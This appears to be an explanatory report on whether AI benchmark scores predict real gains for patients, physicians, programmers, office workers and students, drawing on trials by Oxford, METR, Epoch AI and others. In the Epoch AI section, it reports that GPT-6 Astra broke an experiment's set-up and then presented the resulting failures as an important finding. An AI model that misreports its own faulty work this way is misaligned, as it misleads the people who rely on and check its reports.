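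### Exam scores and users' results

Scores on exam questions would not have predicted these failures. MedQA is a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, and Bean and colleagues took 236 of its questions that mentioned conditions on the doctors' lists. For each scenario, they compared each model's score on the related questions with its users' results.

The models' exam scores were higher than users' success rates in all 30 comparisons for naming a condition and in 26 of 30 for choosing an action. The models usually reached the 60% needed to pass, but in several cases a model scored above 80% while users succeeded less than 20% of the time. Exam scores were largely uncorrelated with users' results, and conversations with simulated patients also predicted those results poorly.

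This is strong evidence against claim 1, that a score predicts the level users reach. It also shows that claim 4 can fail, because models that passed the exam questions didn't help people do better than they would have without a model.

The evidence on claim 2, about how the models rank, is weaker. Llama 3 named relevant conditions most often when working alone, Command R+ mentioned them most often in conversation, and GPT-4o's users named the most in their final answers. But several of these differences could be due to chance, and the trial included only three models. Some exam scores were also imprecise because only six questions matched the tinnitus scenario and ten matched subarachnoid haemorrhage.

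Adam Mahdi, one of the researchers, argues in a University of Oxford announcement (2026) that AI systems need testing with diverse, real users, just as new medicines need clinical trials. The Oxford trial only partly meets this standard, because its participants were paid £2.25 to act as patients and had neither the symptoms nor the fear. Real patients can feel where it hurts and may answer questions more fully, but they may also be too ill to describe the problem well.

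The scenarios covered mostly common conditions, which people may recognise or find with a search engine. A model might help more when the disease is rare, or where people have nothing like the NHS website. The participants also used the models between August and October 2024, and current models are much better.

### Whether newer models ask for missing facts

Better medical knowledge doesn't help much if the patient leaves out the decisive fact. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), a version of the model Qwen3 answered 86% of a set of medical exam questions correctly when it had the full case, but 58% when it had limited information and couldn't ask for more.

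Doctors get the missing facts by taking a history, which means asking about the symptoms, when they began, and the patient's other illnesses and medicines. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, cite a 1975 study in which doctors reached the eventual diagnosis from the referral letter and history alone in 66 of 80 new patients. They argue that most medical benchmarks omit this step because they start with a case that someone has already organized. They call the distance between a patient's vague complaint and a usable description of the problem the "preformulation gap".

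To test whether models close this gap, Hua and colleagues wrote four cases that each start with a short message that sounds harmless or vague. In one, the patient is throwing up and suspects food poisoning. Over the next three messages, they mention thirst, a "sugar problem", a skipped injection and strange breathing. Together, these details suggest diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. In July 2026, the researchers sent the messages to three models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

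In 9 of the 12 conversations, the model's first reply gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. Most first replies also asked questions, but these came after the advice. In the vomiting case, all three models suggested home care, and none asked about long-term illnesses or regular medicines. All three recognised the danger once the patient mentioned skipping insulin. The models were more careful with a patient whose first message was about chest pain.

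The researchers then repeated the conversations with a short instruction to ask the most important questions before giving advice. With the instruction, none of the 12 first replies gave self-care advice first. But it didn't reliably help the models get the information they needed. One simulated patient revealed medical facts only when asked. The patient's diabetes came up before a scripted hint in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of three with it. In another case, where the danger was a blood clot, the patient's long car ride came up in all six conversations.

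This small study shows that the gap still exists in some recent models, but it does not measure how often the gap harms anyone. Hua and colleagues ran each case once per model and condition, chose cases that would expose the problem, and did not compare the models with doctors. The models' final advice was usually cautious. Some interim advice may also be reasonable, provided the patient keeps reading and answers the questions.

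*MedRoundsQA* (2026) compared resident physicians with language models on 60 difficult cases. Both questioned the same simulated patient for up to 20 turns. The residents averaged 29 correct diagnoses, 13 more than the models. They asked questions that distinguished between likely diseases, while the models tended to ask generic ones and were easily misled by patients who described their symptoms poorly.

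Asking more clarifying questions could also have a drawback. According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), people felt better understood and more satisfied when an assistant asked clarifying questions before making a recommendation. But they spent less time checking the recommendation and were more likely to accept it unchanged, even when it was wrong. Clarifying questions might therefore reduce mistakes caused by missing information while making the remaining mistakes more harmful.

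Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a somewhat encouraging study in a real clinic, where physicians watched every chat and never had to stop one for the safety reasons they had set in advance. They corrected or added to as many as six chats. The study took place at one hospital and had no comparison group, so it shows that supervised history-taking is feasible, but not that patients benefited.

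### Tests of ChatGPT Health

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which answers health questions and advises people how urgently to see a doctor. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's sex and whether friends or family had played down the symptoms.

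ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, instead of going to an emergency department, in 51.6% of its responses to emergencies. This figure comes from only four of the 60 cases, all of them asthma attacks or diabetic ketoacidosis. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate check on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, ChatGPT Health never underestimated the urgency.

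The prompt also told the model to give its recommendation as a single letter and not to ask clarifying questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much these requirements mattered by giving the basic versions of the same cases to six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows how often the models' answers to the four emergency cases counted as not urgent enough.

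| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Letter | 17% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | Letter | 21% |

Every free-text answer counted as an error recommended same-day care. Many also told the patient to go to the emergency department under certain conditions, such as a high blood sugar reading. Across all 60 cases, 60% of the free-text answers depended on facts the model didn't have.

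Fraile Navarro and colleagues make a good case that 51.6% is not a stable measure of how models handle emergencies, but they acknowledge that their design can't fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how it was scored. Conditional advice also relies on the patient to carry it out. Someone with suspected ketoacidosis has to measure their blood sugar, compare it with the threshold and act on the result. The Oxford participants often failed to use correct suggestions, so patients may not follow a safe plan even when the model gives them one. Neither study of ChatGPT Health's cases involved patients, so neither could test this.

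### Physicians using AI

In an early trial, physicians failed to use most of a model's medical knowledge, though they should be able to use more of it than the public can because they know which facts matter and can judge a proposed diagnosis. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US physicians up to six difficult cases based on real patients. All the physicians could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders scored their diagnoses, the evidence they gave for and against each one, and their proposed next steps.

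Two later studies reported clear gains. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) used the same cases and scoring with 70 physicians, but gave them a customised GPT-4 and a set procedure. Physicians pasted in the whole case and either saw the AI's opinion first or wrote their own first. When they wrote their own first, the AI then compared the two opinions and pointed out any disagreements.

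In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), 97 clinicians worked on complex kidney disease cases. Those in the AI group answered each case, then saw GPT-5's suggestions and could revise their answer. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the clinician's top three.

| Study | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
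|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 85% (AI first) or 82% (AI second) | 87% or 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

(Everett and colleagues give both figures for the AI alone.)

The difference between the GPT-4 studies suggests that how physicians work with a model matters as much as its medical knowledge. Pasting in the whole case prevents incomplete descriptions, and an explicit list of disagreements makes a good suggestion harder to overlook. But Everett and colleagues ran their study a year later, when physicians may have been more used to AI. The study's 75% baseline also came from physicians' answers before they saw the AI's opinion, so some of that group's improvement could have come from reconsidering the case.

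In the kidney trial, the AI had all the information, but clinicians often kept their wrong answers when its suggestions were right. This situation arose in 178 answers, and clinicians corrected only 85 of them, so about half of GPT-5's advantage reached the final answers. The trial may still overstate the benefit in ordinary practice, because the control group had no other reference sources to consult.

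Other trials have found larger gains. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial of 68 students, those with a language model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Bentegeac and colleagues also cite a trial by Qazi and colleagues in a lower-middle-income country, where physicians who had taken a course on using AI scored 71.4% with a model and 42.6% without it. Claim 4, that people do better with the model than without it, therefore holds for some clinicians and tasks.

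These trials differed in model, cases, procedure and comparison group, so their results don't establish that better models alone reduce the loss. To isolate the model's effect, researchers would have to randomly assign users to an older or a newer model under the same conditions.

Outside language models, some of the best evidence of benefit comes from AI that reads medical images, where nobody has to describe the problem. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a trial of more than 105,000 women in Sweden's breast screening programme. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening, and reduced the work of reading scans by 44%. Sánchez concludes that a model's accuracy alone can't show whether clinicians benefit. (The review calls Goh's trial the only randomized one on open-ended diagnosis, which overlooks the kidney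 trial.)

Some of a model's advice will be wrong, so getting physicians to accept more of it is not enough. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer with citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When physicians were initially wrong and the AI was right, they adopted its answer 76.9% of the time if they thought a citation supported it and 34.0% of the time if they didn't.

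Citations that seemed to support a wrong answer were just as persuasive. When physicians were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no supporting citation, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought there was one. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the citations at random, so harder questions may explain part of the difference. Still, a feature that helps users accept correct answers could also make it harder for them to reject wrong ones.

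## Whether scores on coding and office tasks predict gains at work

Programmers can catch a model's mistakes more easily than patients can, because they can run its code and see whether it works. Coding benchmarks also resemble programming work more closely than medical exams resemble consultations. Even so, experienced programmers in a 2025 trial took longer to finish their work when they were allowed to use AI. Newer tools probably save them time, but researchers have struggled to measure how much.

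### Experienced developers who took longer with AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, using AI tools from February to June 2025. METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on theirs for an average of five years.

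Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported how long each task took, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for. Because they had defined the tasks before the coin flip, they couldn't look more productive by splitting the work into smaller pieces.

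The effect of AI is

(average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

so a negative number means that AI saved time. Across 246 tasks, the result was +19%, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%. This figure adjusts for difficulty, because chance had given the AI group slightly harder tasks. Almost everyone had expected the opposite.

| | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
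| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the developers | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

On a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, a typical developer would have needed 119 minutes with AI and would have believed the task took 80. The developers' forecasts of how long tasks would take with AI correlated with the actual times at 0.64, so they could tell fairly well which tasks were long, even though they misjudged how AI would affect the time.

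Screen recordings suggest that the extra time went to prompting the AI, waiting for it and reading its output. Developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up than they did without AI. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its work. The slowdown was larger on tasks they already knew well, and many said the AI lacked their unwritten knowledge of the project. Becker and colleagues treat these explanations as suggestive because they examined 21 possible factors with data from only 16 people.

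At the time, the best models could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own. A score like that therefore didn't guarantee that people would do better with the model than without it (claim 4), at least if they were experts working on familiar code. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result more widely, because AI may help a lot with new projects and unfamiliar code. They cite two earlier experiments in which AI made programmers 21% and 56% faster on tasks invented for the experiments.

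### The second trial and why it broke down

METR began another trial in August 2025, when many developers had started using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a whole coding task. METR (2026) reports results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial were 18% faster with AI (confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower). The 47 new developers were 4% faster (from 15% faster to 9% slower). Both intervals include no change in speed, so either result could be due to chance.

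METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Some declined to join the trial. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of it to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

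For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 10 hours by hand, and AI halves the time for five of them and doesn't change the time for the rest. AI would save 25% of the 100 hours. If the developer withholds three of the tasks that AI speeds up, the trial understates the benefit, because it covers 70 hours of work and AI saves only 10 of them, or about 14%.

METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent ran, found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

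The returning developers went from 19% slower with AI to 18% faster, as one would expect if better models help more. But there were only ten of them, they could hold back tasks, and they earned a third of their earlier pay, so the change is weak evidence that rising scores brought the improvement. METR is considering shorter and more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, and experiments in which everyone gets the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have no reason to hold back tasks, but the keenest users of AI would be even less likely to sign up.

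### Code that passes the tests but fails the review

Part of the gap between coding scores and developers' results may come from how benchmarks grade code. SWE-bench Verified uses automated tests, but in a real project, a maintainer also reads the code and decides whether to accept it.

METR (2026) had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 296 fixes written by five models, released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each fix. Since reviewers can be fussy or inconsistent, METR also gave them 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with an acceptance rate of 34% would get an adjusted score of 50%.

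Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 points lower on average than they did on the automated tests. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that passed. Some fixes ignored the project's style or were too wordy, while others broke code elsewhere in the program or didn't solve the problem.

The tests also missed differences in code quality between models. GPT-5's code was of substantially lower quality than that of Anthropic's models. Code quality improved from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the number of fixes that passed the tests rose only from 60 to 63 out of 95.

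Automated tests can be too strict as well as too lenient. OpenAI notes in an analysis of coding benchmarks that developers often write a test to check one particular change, so the test may reject other valid solutions. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every fix that failed the tests. When it checked this on 27 problems, it found a valid fix among the failures for only one. OpenAI found faulty tests far more often when it audited problems that models often failed. If OpenAI's rate is closer to the truth, the gap between the share of fixes that pass the tests and the share that maintainers would accept is smaller than 24 points.

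The models had a single attempt, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and revise, so METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. A user can ask an AI for revisions too, but then has to spend time reading the code and explaining what is wrong with it.

### Whether better coding models make programmers faster

METR's trials compared AI with no AI, so they can't show whether a higher-scoring model would have helped more. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 243 programmers, most of them students. Participants had 35 minutes to complete as many short tasks as they could. A control group had no AI, and everyone else had one of seven models, which either suggested code as they typed or answered questions in a chat window. As in ChatBench, the model didn't see the task unless the participant described it.

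The models fell into four levels of ability on benchmarks such as HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The results below are listed from the weakest models to the strongest.

| Model | Average time per task, compared with 400 seconds without AI |
|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds longer |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds shorter |
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds shorter |
| GPT-4o | 60 seconds shorter |

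Only the time saved with GPT-3.5 was statistically significant, and no model clearly increased the number of tasks people completed. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that better benchmark scores lead to higher productivity, but not proportionally. In the chat version, CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher than CodeLlama-7b on HumanEval, and its users were about 23% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but its users were only about 8% faster, a difference that could be due to chance.

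This modestly supports claim 2, that people do better with the higher-scoring model, when the lower-scoring one is very weak. It is evidence against claim 3, that the difference in scores predicts the difference between users. With about 25 to 35 people per model, the trial could easily have missed moderate differences among the better models. The researchers also added GPT-4o later instead of assigning people to it at random with the rest.

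The effect also depended on the type of task. With AI, people took about 26% less time to rearrange data and about 17% less to edit existing code, but about 11% more on algorithmic problems, which came from HumanEval. If that pattern is real, AI helped people least with the problems that HumanEval uses to compare models.

How often users accepted a model's suggestions was also a poor guide to how much it helped them. People accepted 5% of CodeLlama-34b's suggestions and 9% of those from the weaker CodeLlama-7b, although they worked faster with CodeLlama-34b. Some complained that CodeLlama-34b's suggestions had nothing to do with their code, and others that its chat replies were slow.

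All of these models are now far behind the best. In Merali's later experiments, translators worked faster with better models, but the pattern was less clear for consultants and analysts.

### Benchmarks built from paid work

Another way to predict gains at work is to build a benchmark from work someone has already paid for. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 freelance projects, including architectural drawings, animations, games and data analyses. Each includes a written brief, any files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

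An AI agent gets the brief and files and produces its own version. Trained evaluators compare this with the professional's version and judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which they judge the AI's work acceptable and at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues tried using a detailed checklist for each project, but a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. The evaluators' overall judgements agreed more than 94% of the time.

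In October 2025, the best agent's automation rate, the share of projects it completed to a professional standard, was 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. That test also used better software for letting models use tools and work in steps. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

Clients who hand over similar projects may still get worse results than the automation rate suggests. The person who did the original job also supplied the brief, which helped Mazeika and colleagues make sure it was complete. Real clients often leave things out. The index also excludes projects that require discussion with the client and some kinds of work that are hard to judge on a web page, such as the programming behind a website.

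High scores on realistic tasks have not always come with visible economic effects. GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, uses tasks from a wide range of occupations. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it soon after its release, but Epoch AI observed in early 2026 that AI's effects on the economy remained muted. Companies may need time to reorganise their work. The scores may also exaggerate how well models do on tasks they haven't seen.

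Mercor, a company that makes evaluations for AI developers, has tested models on an extended version of GDPval with tasks that it keeps private.

| Model | Original GDPval | Mercor's version |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

The lower scores may only mean that Mercor's tasks are harder. The change in order is more worrying for someone choosing a model, because Fable 5 went from last to first. Mercor has a commercial reason to show that public benchmarks fall short, but the other four models are within 1.5 points of each other on the original, too close to rank with confidence.

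Making a benchmark harder can make it less like ordinary work. APEX-Agents contains tasks that bankers, consultants and lawyers created, and its makers used language models to help make some of them harder. Epoch AI says it is unclear how far this made the tasks unrepresentative of the actual jobs.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

An employer can avoid much of this uncertainty by testing models on its own tasks. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 of its tasks, including designing graphics and planning research projects, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to each other, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task.

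*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% on Epoch's own work, even though Astra was ahead on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. By the next month, Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on the index, a record according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it. But on Epoch's own work, GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

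A customer who relied on the index would have had no reason to prefer either model in November, although one was much better at this work. But Fable 5.2 isn't the better choice for every employer, because which model is more useful can depend on the tasks and on how much a good result is worth. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, despite finding it poor at software engineering. The paper also describes Fable 5.2 as expensive.

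Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected each of these pieces of work, or sent it back for changes, if an employee had submitted it. An average of 65% therefore doesn't mean that a model can do 65% of the job. The Remote Labor Index gives no credit for unacceptable work, so the same results would have scored about zero under its rule.

Some of the mistakes were also hard to spot. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' answers so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A reader who didn't check the set-up might have believed it.

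The benefit can come suddenly when a model reaches the full standard. An improvement from 50% to 65% may save an employer very little time if someone still has to find and fix the errors, while the last few points may save nearly all the time the task takes. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on its first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

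### What people think they save

Trials have become harder to run, so much of the newer evidence comes from surveys of workers or counts of what they produce. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents' estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question. The difference makes sense if people use AI partly for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do.

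METR has some doubts about these figures. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers had been in the 2025 trial. Those developers believed their tasks took 80% as long with AI as without it, but the tasks actually took 119% as long, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey's respondents made the same error, a reported threefold increase in speed would really be about twofold. That would still be a large benefit, but nobody knows whether the error is the same with newer tools and different people.

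Counting code avoids relying on people's impressions. According to Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, people at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa estimates from this that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' total output, but notes that others at METR disagree. The estimate assumes that each line of code is worth as much as before and that the code is no more verbose. In the 2025 trial, developers using AI wrote 47% more lines for each hour they had forecast the work would take, but they took longer than they did without AI.

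Epoch AI instead had three AI models estimate how long an experienced developer would have needed to make each change to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by hand. By their estimates, a single contributor's changes would have taken more than 24 hours on a small but growing share of days. Output on that scale is hard to explain unless AI saved a lot of time on those days, though the estimates may be wrong and some of the code may not have been worth writing by hand.

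### What it costs to check delegated work

A benchmark score is a better guide to gains at work when people delegate whole tasks, as long as the benchmark contains similar tasks and its graders are as demanding as the person who will use the result. Automated tests for code are not that demanding, as METR's maintainers showed, but the grading in the Remote Labor Index comes fairly close. Someone still has to check which pieces of work are acceptable.

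Suppose a project takes a person H hours, an AI does it acceptably with probability p, and checking the result takes C hours. If the person has to redo every failed project from scratch, delegating takes an average of

C + (1 − p)H

hours of human time. This is less than H only when C is less than pH. For the median project in the index, H is 11.5 hours. At a success rate of 2.5%, delegating saves time only if checking takes less than about 17 minutes. At 41.3%, it saves time as long as checking takes less than about 4.7 hours. The higher score therefore makes a great practical difference, because few people could properly review an architectural plan in 17 minutes, but many could in a morning.

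The calculation leaves out the price of the AI. It assumes that the AI is equally likely to succeed on long and short projects and that the person notices every failure. Delegating looks better if failed work needs only small repairs, and worse if a serious error goes unnoticed.

Mazeika and colleagues propose a measure of savings called autoflation. It is the percentage by which the total cost of the projects would fall if each one went to the cheapest worker, human or AI, who could complete it acceptably. The formula sets the cost of a failed AI attempt to infinity, so that project goes to the human. But a client doesn't know in advance which attempts will fail, and the formula doesn't include the cost of finding out.

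How hard AI work is to check also depends on who checks it. A maintainer can judge a 17-line fix to a familiar program fairly quickly, but someone who hired an architect because they can't read building plans may not be able to judge an AI's plans at all. Even programmers may find checking harder over time if they let AI write most of their code and lose skills as a result.

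## Whether getting answers from AI helps or harms learning

A student who hands homework over to AI may never learn the skill, whereas programmers who hand over most of their code usually know how to program already. In several randomized trials, people who could get ready-made answers from a chatbot did worse on a later unaided test than people without one, but in other trials, students with a chatbot learned more.

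### A trial in Turkish mathematics classes

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports a trial with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. The paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. In the autumn of 2023, about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 each had four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic, and the students worked through practice problems and then took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades.

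The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions, which differed only in the practice part. The control group had textbooks and notes. A second group could also use GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT. Its hidden prompt contained the problem and instructions for GPT-4 to tutor the student and do what the student asked. The third group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model and chat window, but its prompt contained the correct answer, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints without revealing the full solution.

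One problem asks for the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. A student who asked GPT Base for the answer would usually get a full solution, right or wrong. GPT Tutor would ask what the student had tried. Its instructions included the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, and said that if the student hadn't started, it should ask what they knew about the slopes of parallel lines.

The table gives average scores out of 100. For the two AI groups, it adds the estimated effect to the control group's average.

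| | Control | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice problems | 28.4 | 42.1 | 64.5 |
| Unaided exam | 32.1 | 26.7 | 31.7 |

Compared with the control group, GPT Base's users scored 48% higher during practice but 17% lower on the exam. GPT Tutor's users scored 127% higher during practice and about the same on the exam.

The 17% drop is 5.4 points, or about 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread), enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. This estimate adjusts for earlier grades, teachers and other differences between groups. A simpler comparison that the researchers planned in advance gives a drop of 3.5 points. For GPT Tutor, the margin of error runs from about 3 points worse than the control group to 2 points better, so the trial provides no evidence that even the careful version taught students anything extra.

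### How students used the two versions

In the fourth session, 36% of students' first messages to GPT Base asked for the answer, and another 26% just repeated the question. With GPT Tutor, the most common first message was the student's own attempt at an answer. Students also sent GPT Tutor more messages per problem, and the number grew as they got used to it.

GPT Base could have harmed learning by giving students wrong answers or by letting them skip the practice. Bastani and colleagues tested its accuracy by asking it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, and it was right only 51% of the time. If its mistakes had misled students, exam scores should have been lowest on problems that resembled the ones it got wrong. Its errors in reasoning did lower practice scores, but they had no clear effect on the matching exam problems. The researchers conclude that students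 were copying answers and using GPT Base as a "crutch".

Judging by the messages, students probably copied answers, but the analysis can't rule out that GPT Base's errors explain the exam loss. For problems on which GPT Base made no errors, the estimated loss was 3.5 points, with a margin of error that includes zero. A more accurate model might therefore have done less harm.

Students didn't notice the loss. After each exam, GPT Base users rated their own learning and performance as highly as the control group rated its own. GPT Tutor users rated their own performance higher than the control group did, although the two groups' scores were about the same. GPT Base users were also willing to give up about 2 more minutes of exam time for the AI's help than the control group was, and GPT Tutor users nearly 4 more. A company that relied on student surveys would have concluded that GPT Base did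 no harm and that GPT Tutor raised exam scores.

### One model with two results

Both versions used GPT-4, so the model's benchmark scores were the same, but they led to different exam results. A customer who knew only GPT-4's score on MMLU or MATH couldn't have predicted whether a class would learn less with it. GPT Base improved students' work on the practice problems but lowered their scores on the later exam, when they no longer had it. Claim 4, that people do better with the model than without it, therefore held only for the practice problems.

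The comparison is imperfect because GPT Tutor had the teachers' solutions and GPT Base did not, so they were not equally accurate on these 57 problems even though they ran on the same model. A benchmark that tested the finished products on these problems might have given them different scores, but it might have favored GPT Base, since GPT Tutor's hints would earn no marks. The trial therefore shows that a score for the underlying model isn't enough to predict how much students will learn from a product built on it, but it doesn't show that accuracy is irrelevant.

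The study also doesn't show which safeguard mattered. GPT Tutor's instructions included a rule against giving answers and hints written by experienced teachers. Separating the effects of the two would have required a fourth group whose chatbot had the solutions and the hints but gave answers freely.

Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, described GPT Tutor's instructions as fairly simple in an interview for Dolan (2026), *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. More elaborate tutors might do better. The trial also covered only one subject at one school, when chatbots were still a novelty.

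### Whether people give up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments that randomly assigned adults recruited online to solve problems with or without GPT-5 in a sidebar. To avoid wrong answers, the researchers gave the AI the correct solutions in advance. Someone who typed "answer?" got the answer at once. After 10 to 15 minutes, the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to solve alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

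| Experiment | People analysed | Correct, AI group | Correct, control | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The losses in correct answers were 0.45, 0.20 and 0.42 standard deviations. The first figure is probably too high because the researchers in that experiment excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, and people who couldn't do fractions could pass this check by asking the AI. The exclusions removed 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group, which left more weak students in the AI group.

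The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the AI appeared. It also gave the control group a sidebar with old solutions, which disappeared when the AI did. This larger, better-designed experiment found the smallest loss, and its difference in skipping could easily be due to chance. The evidence that AI users solved fewer problems afterwards is therefore stronger than the evidence that they gave up more often.

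The results may also reflect a lack of warm-up more than a loss of ability. The control group had just done 11 similar problems by hand, and much of the AI group had not. Some people may also have been annoyed when the help was removed. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect would last an hour.

In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the AI to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints. But people chose for themselves how to use the AI, so these groups may have differed from the start. The 12% who said they hadn't used the AI solved 89%, compared with 77% for the control group, although neither had any help from AI. That gap must come from chance or from differences in the kind of person who chose not to use it. The same could be true of much of the gap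 between people who wanted hints and people who wanted answers.

### Programmers learning a new tool

Most adults have already learned fractions, but in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people learning something new. They recruited 52 programmers who regularly used the language Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. A randomly chosen half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

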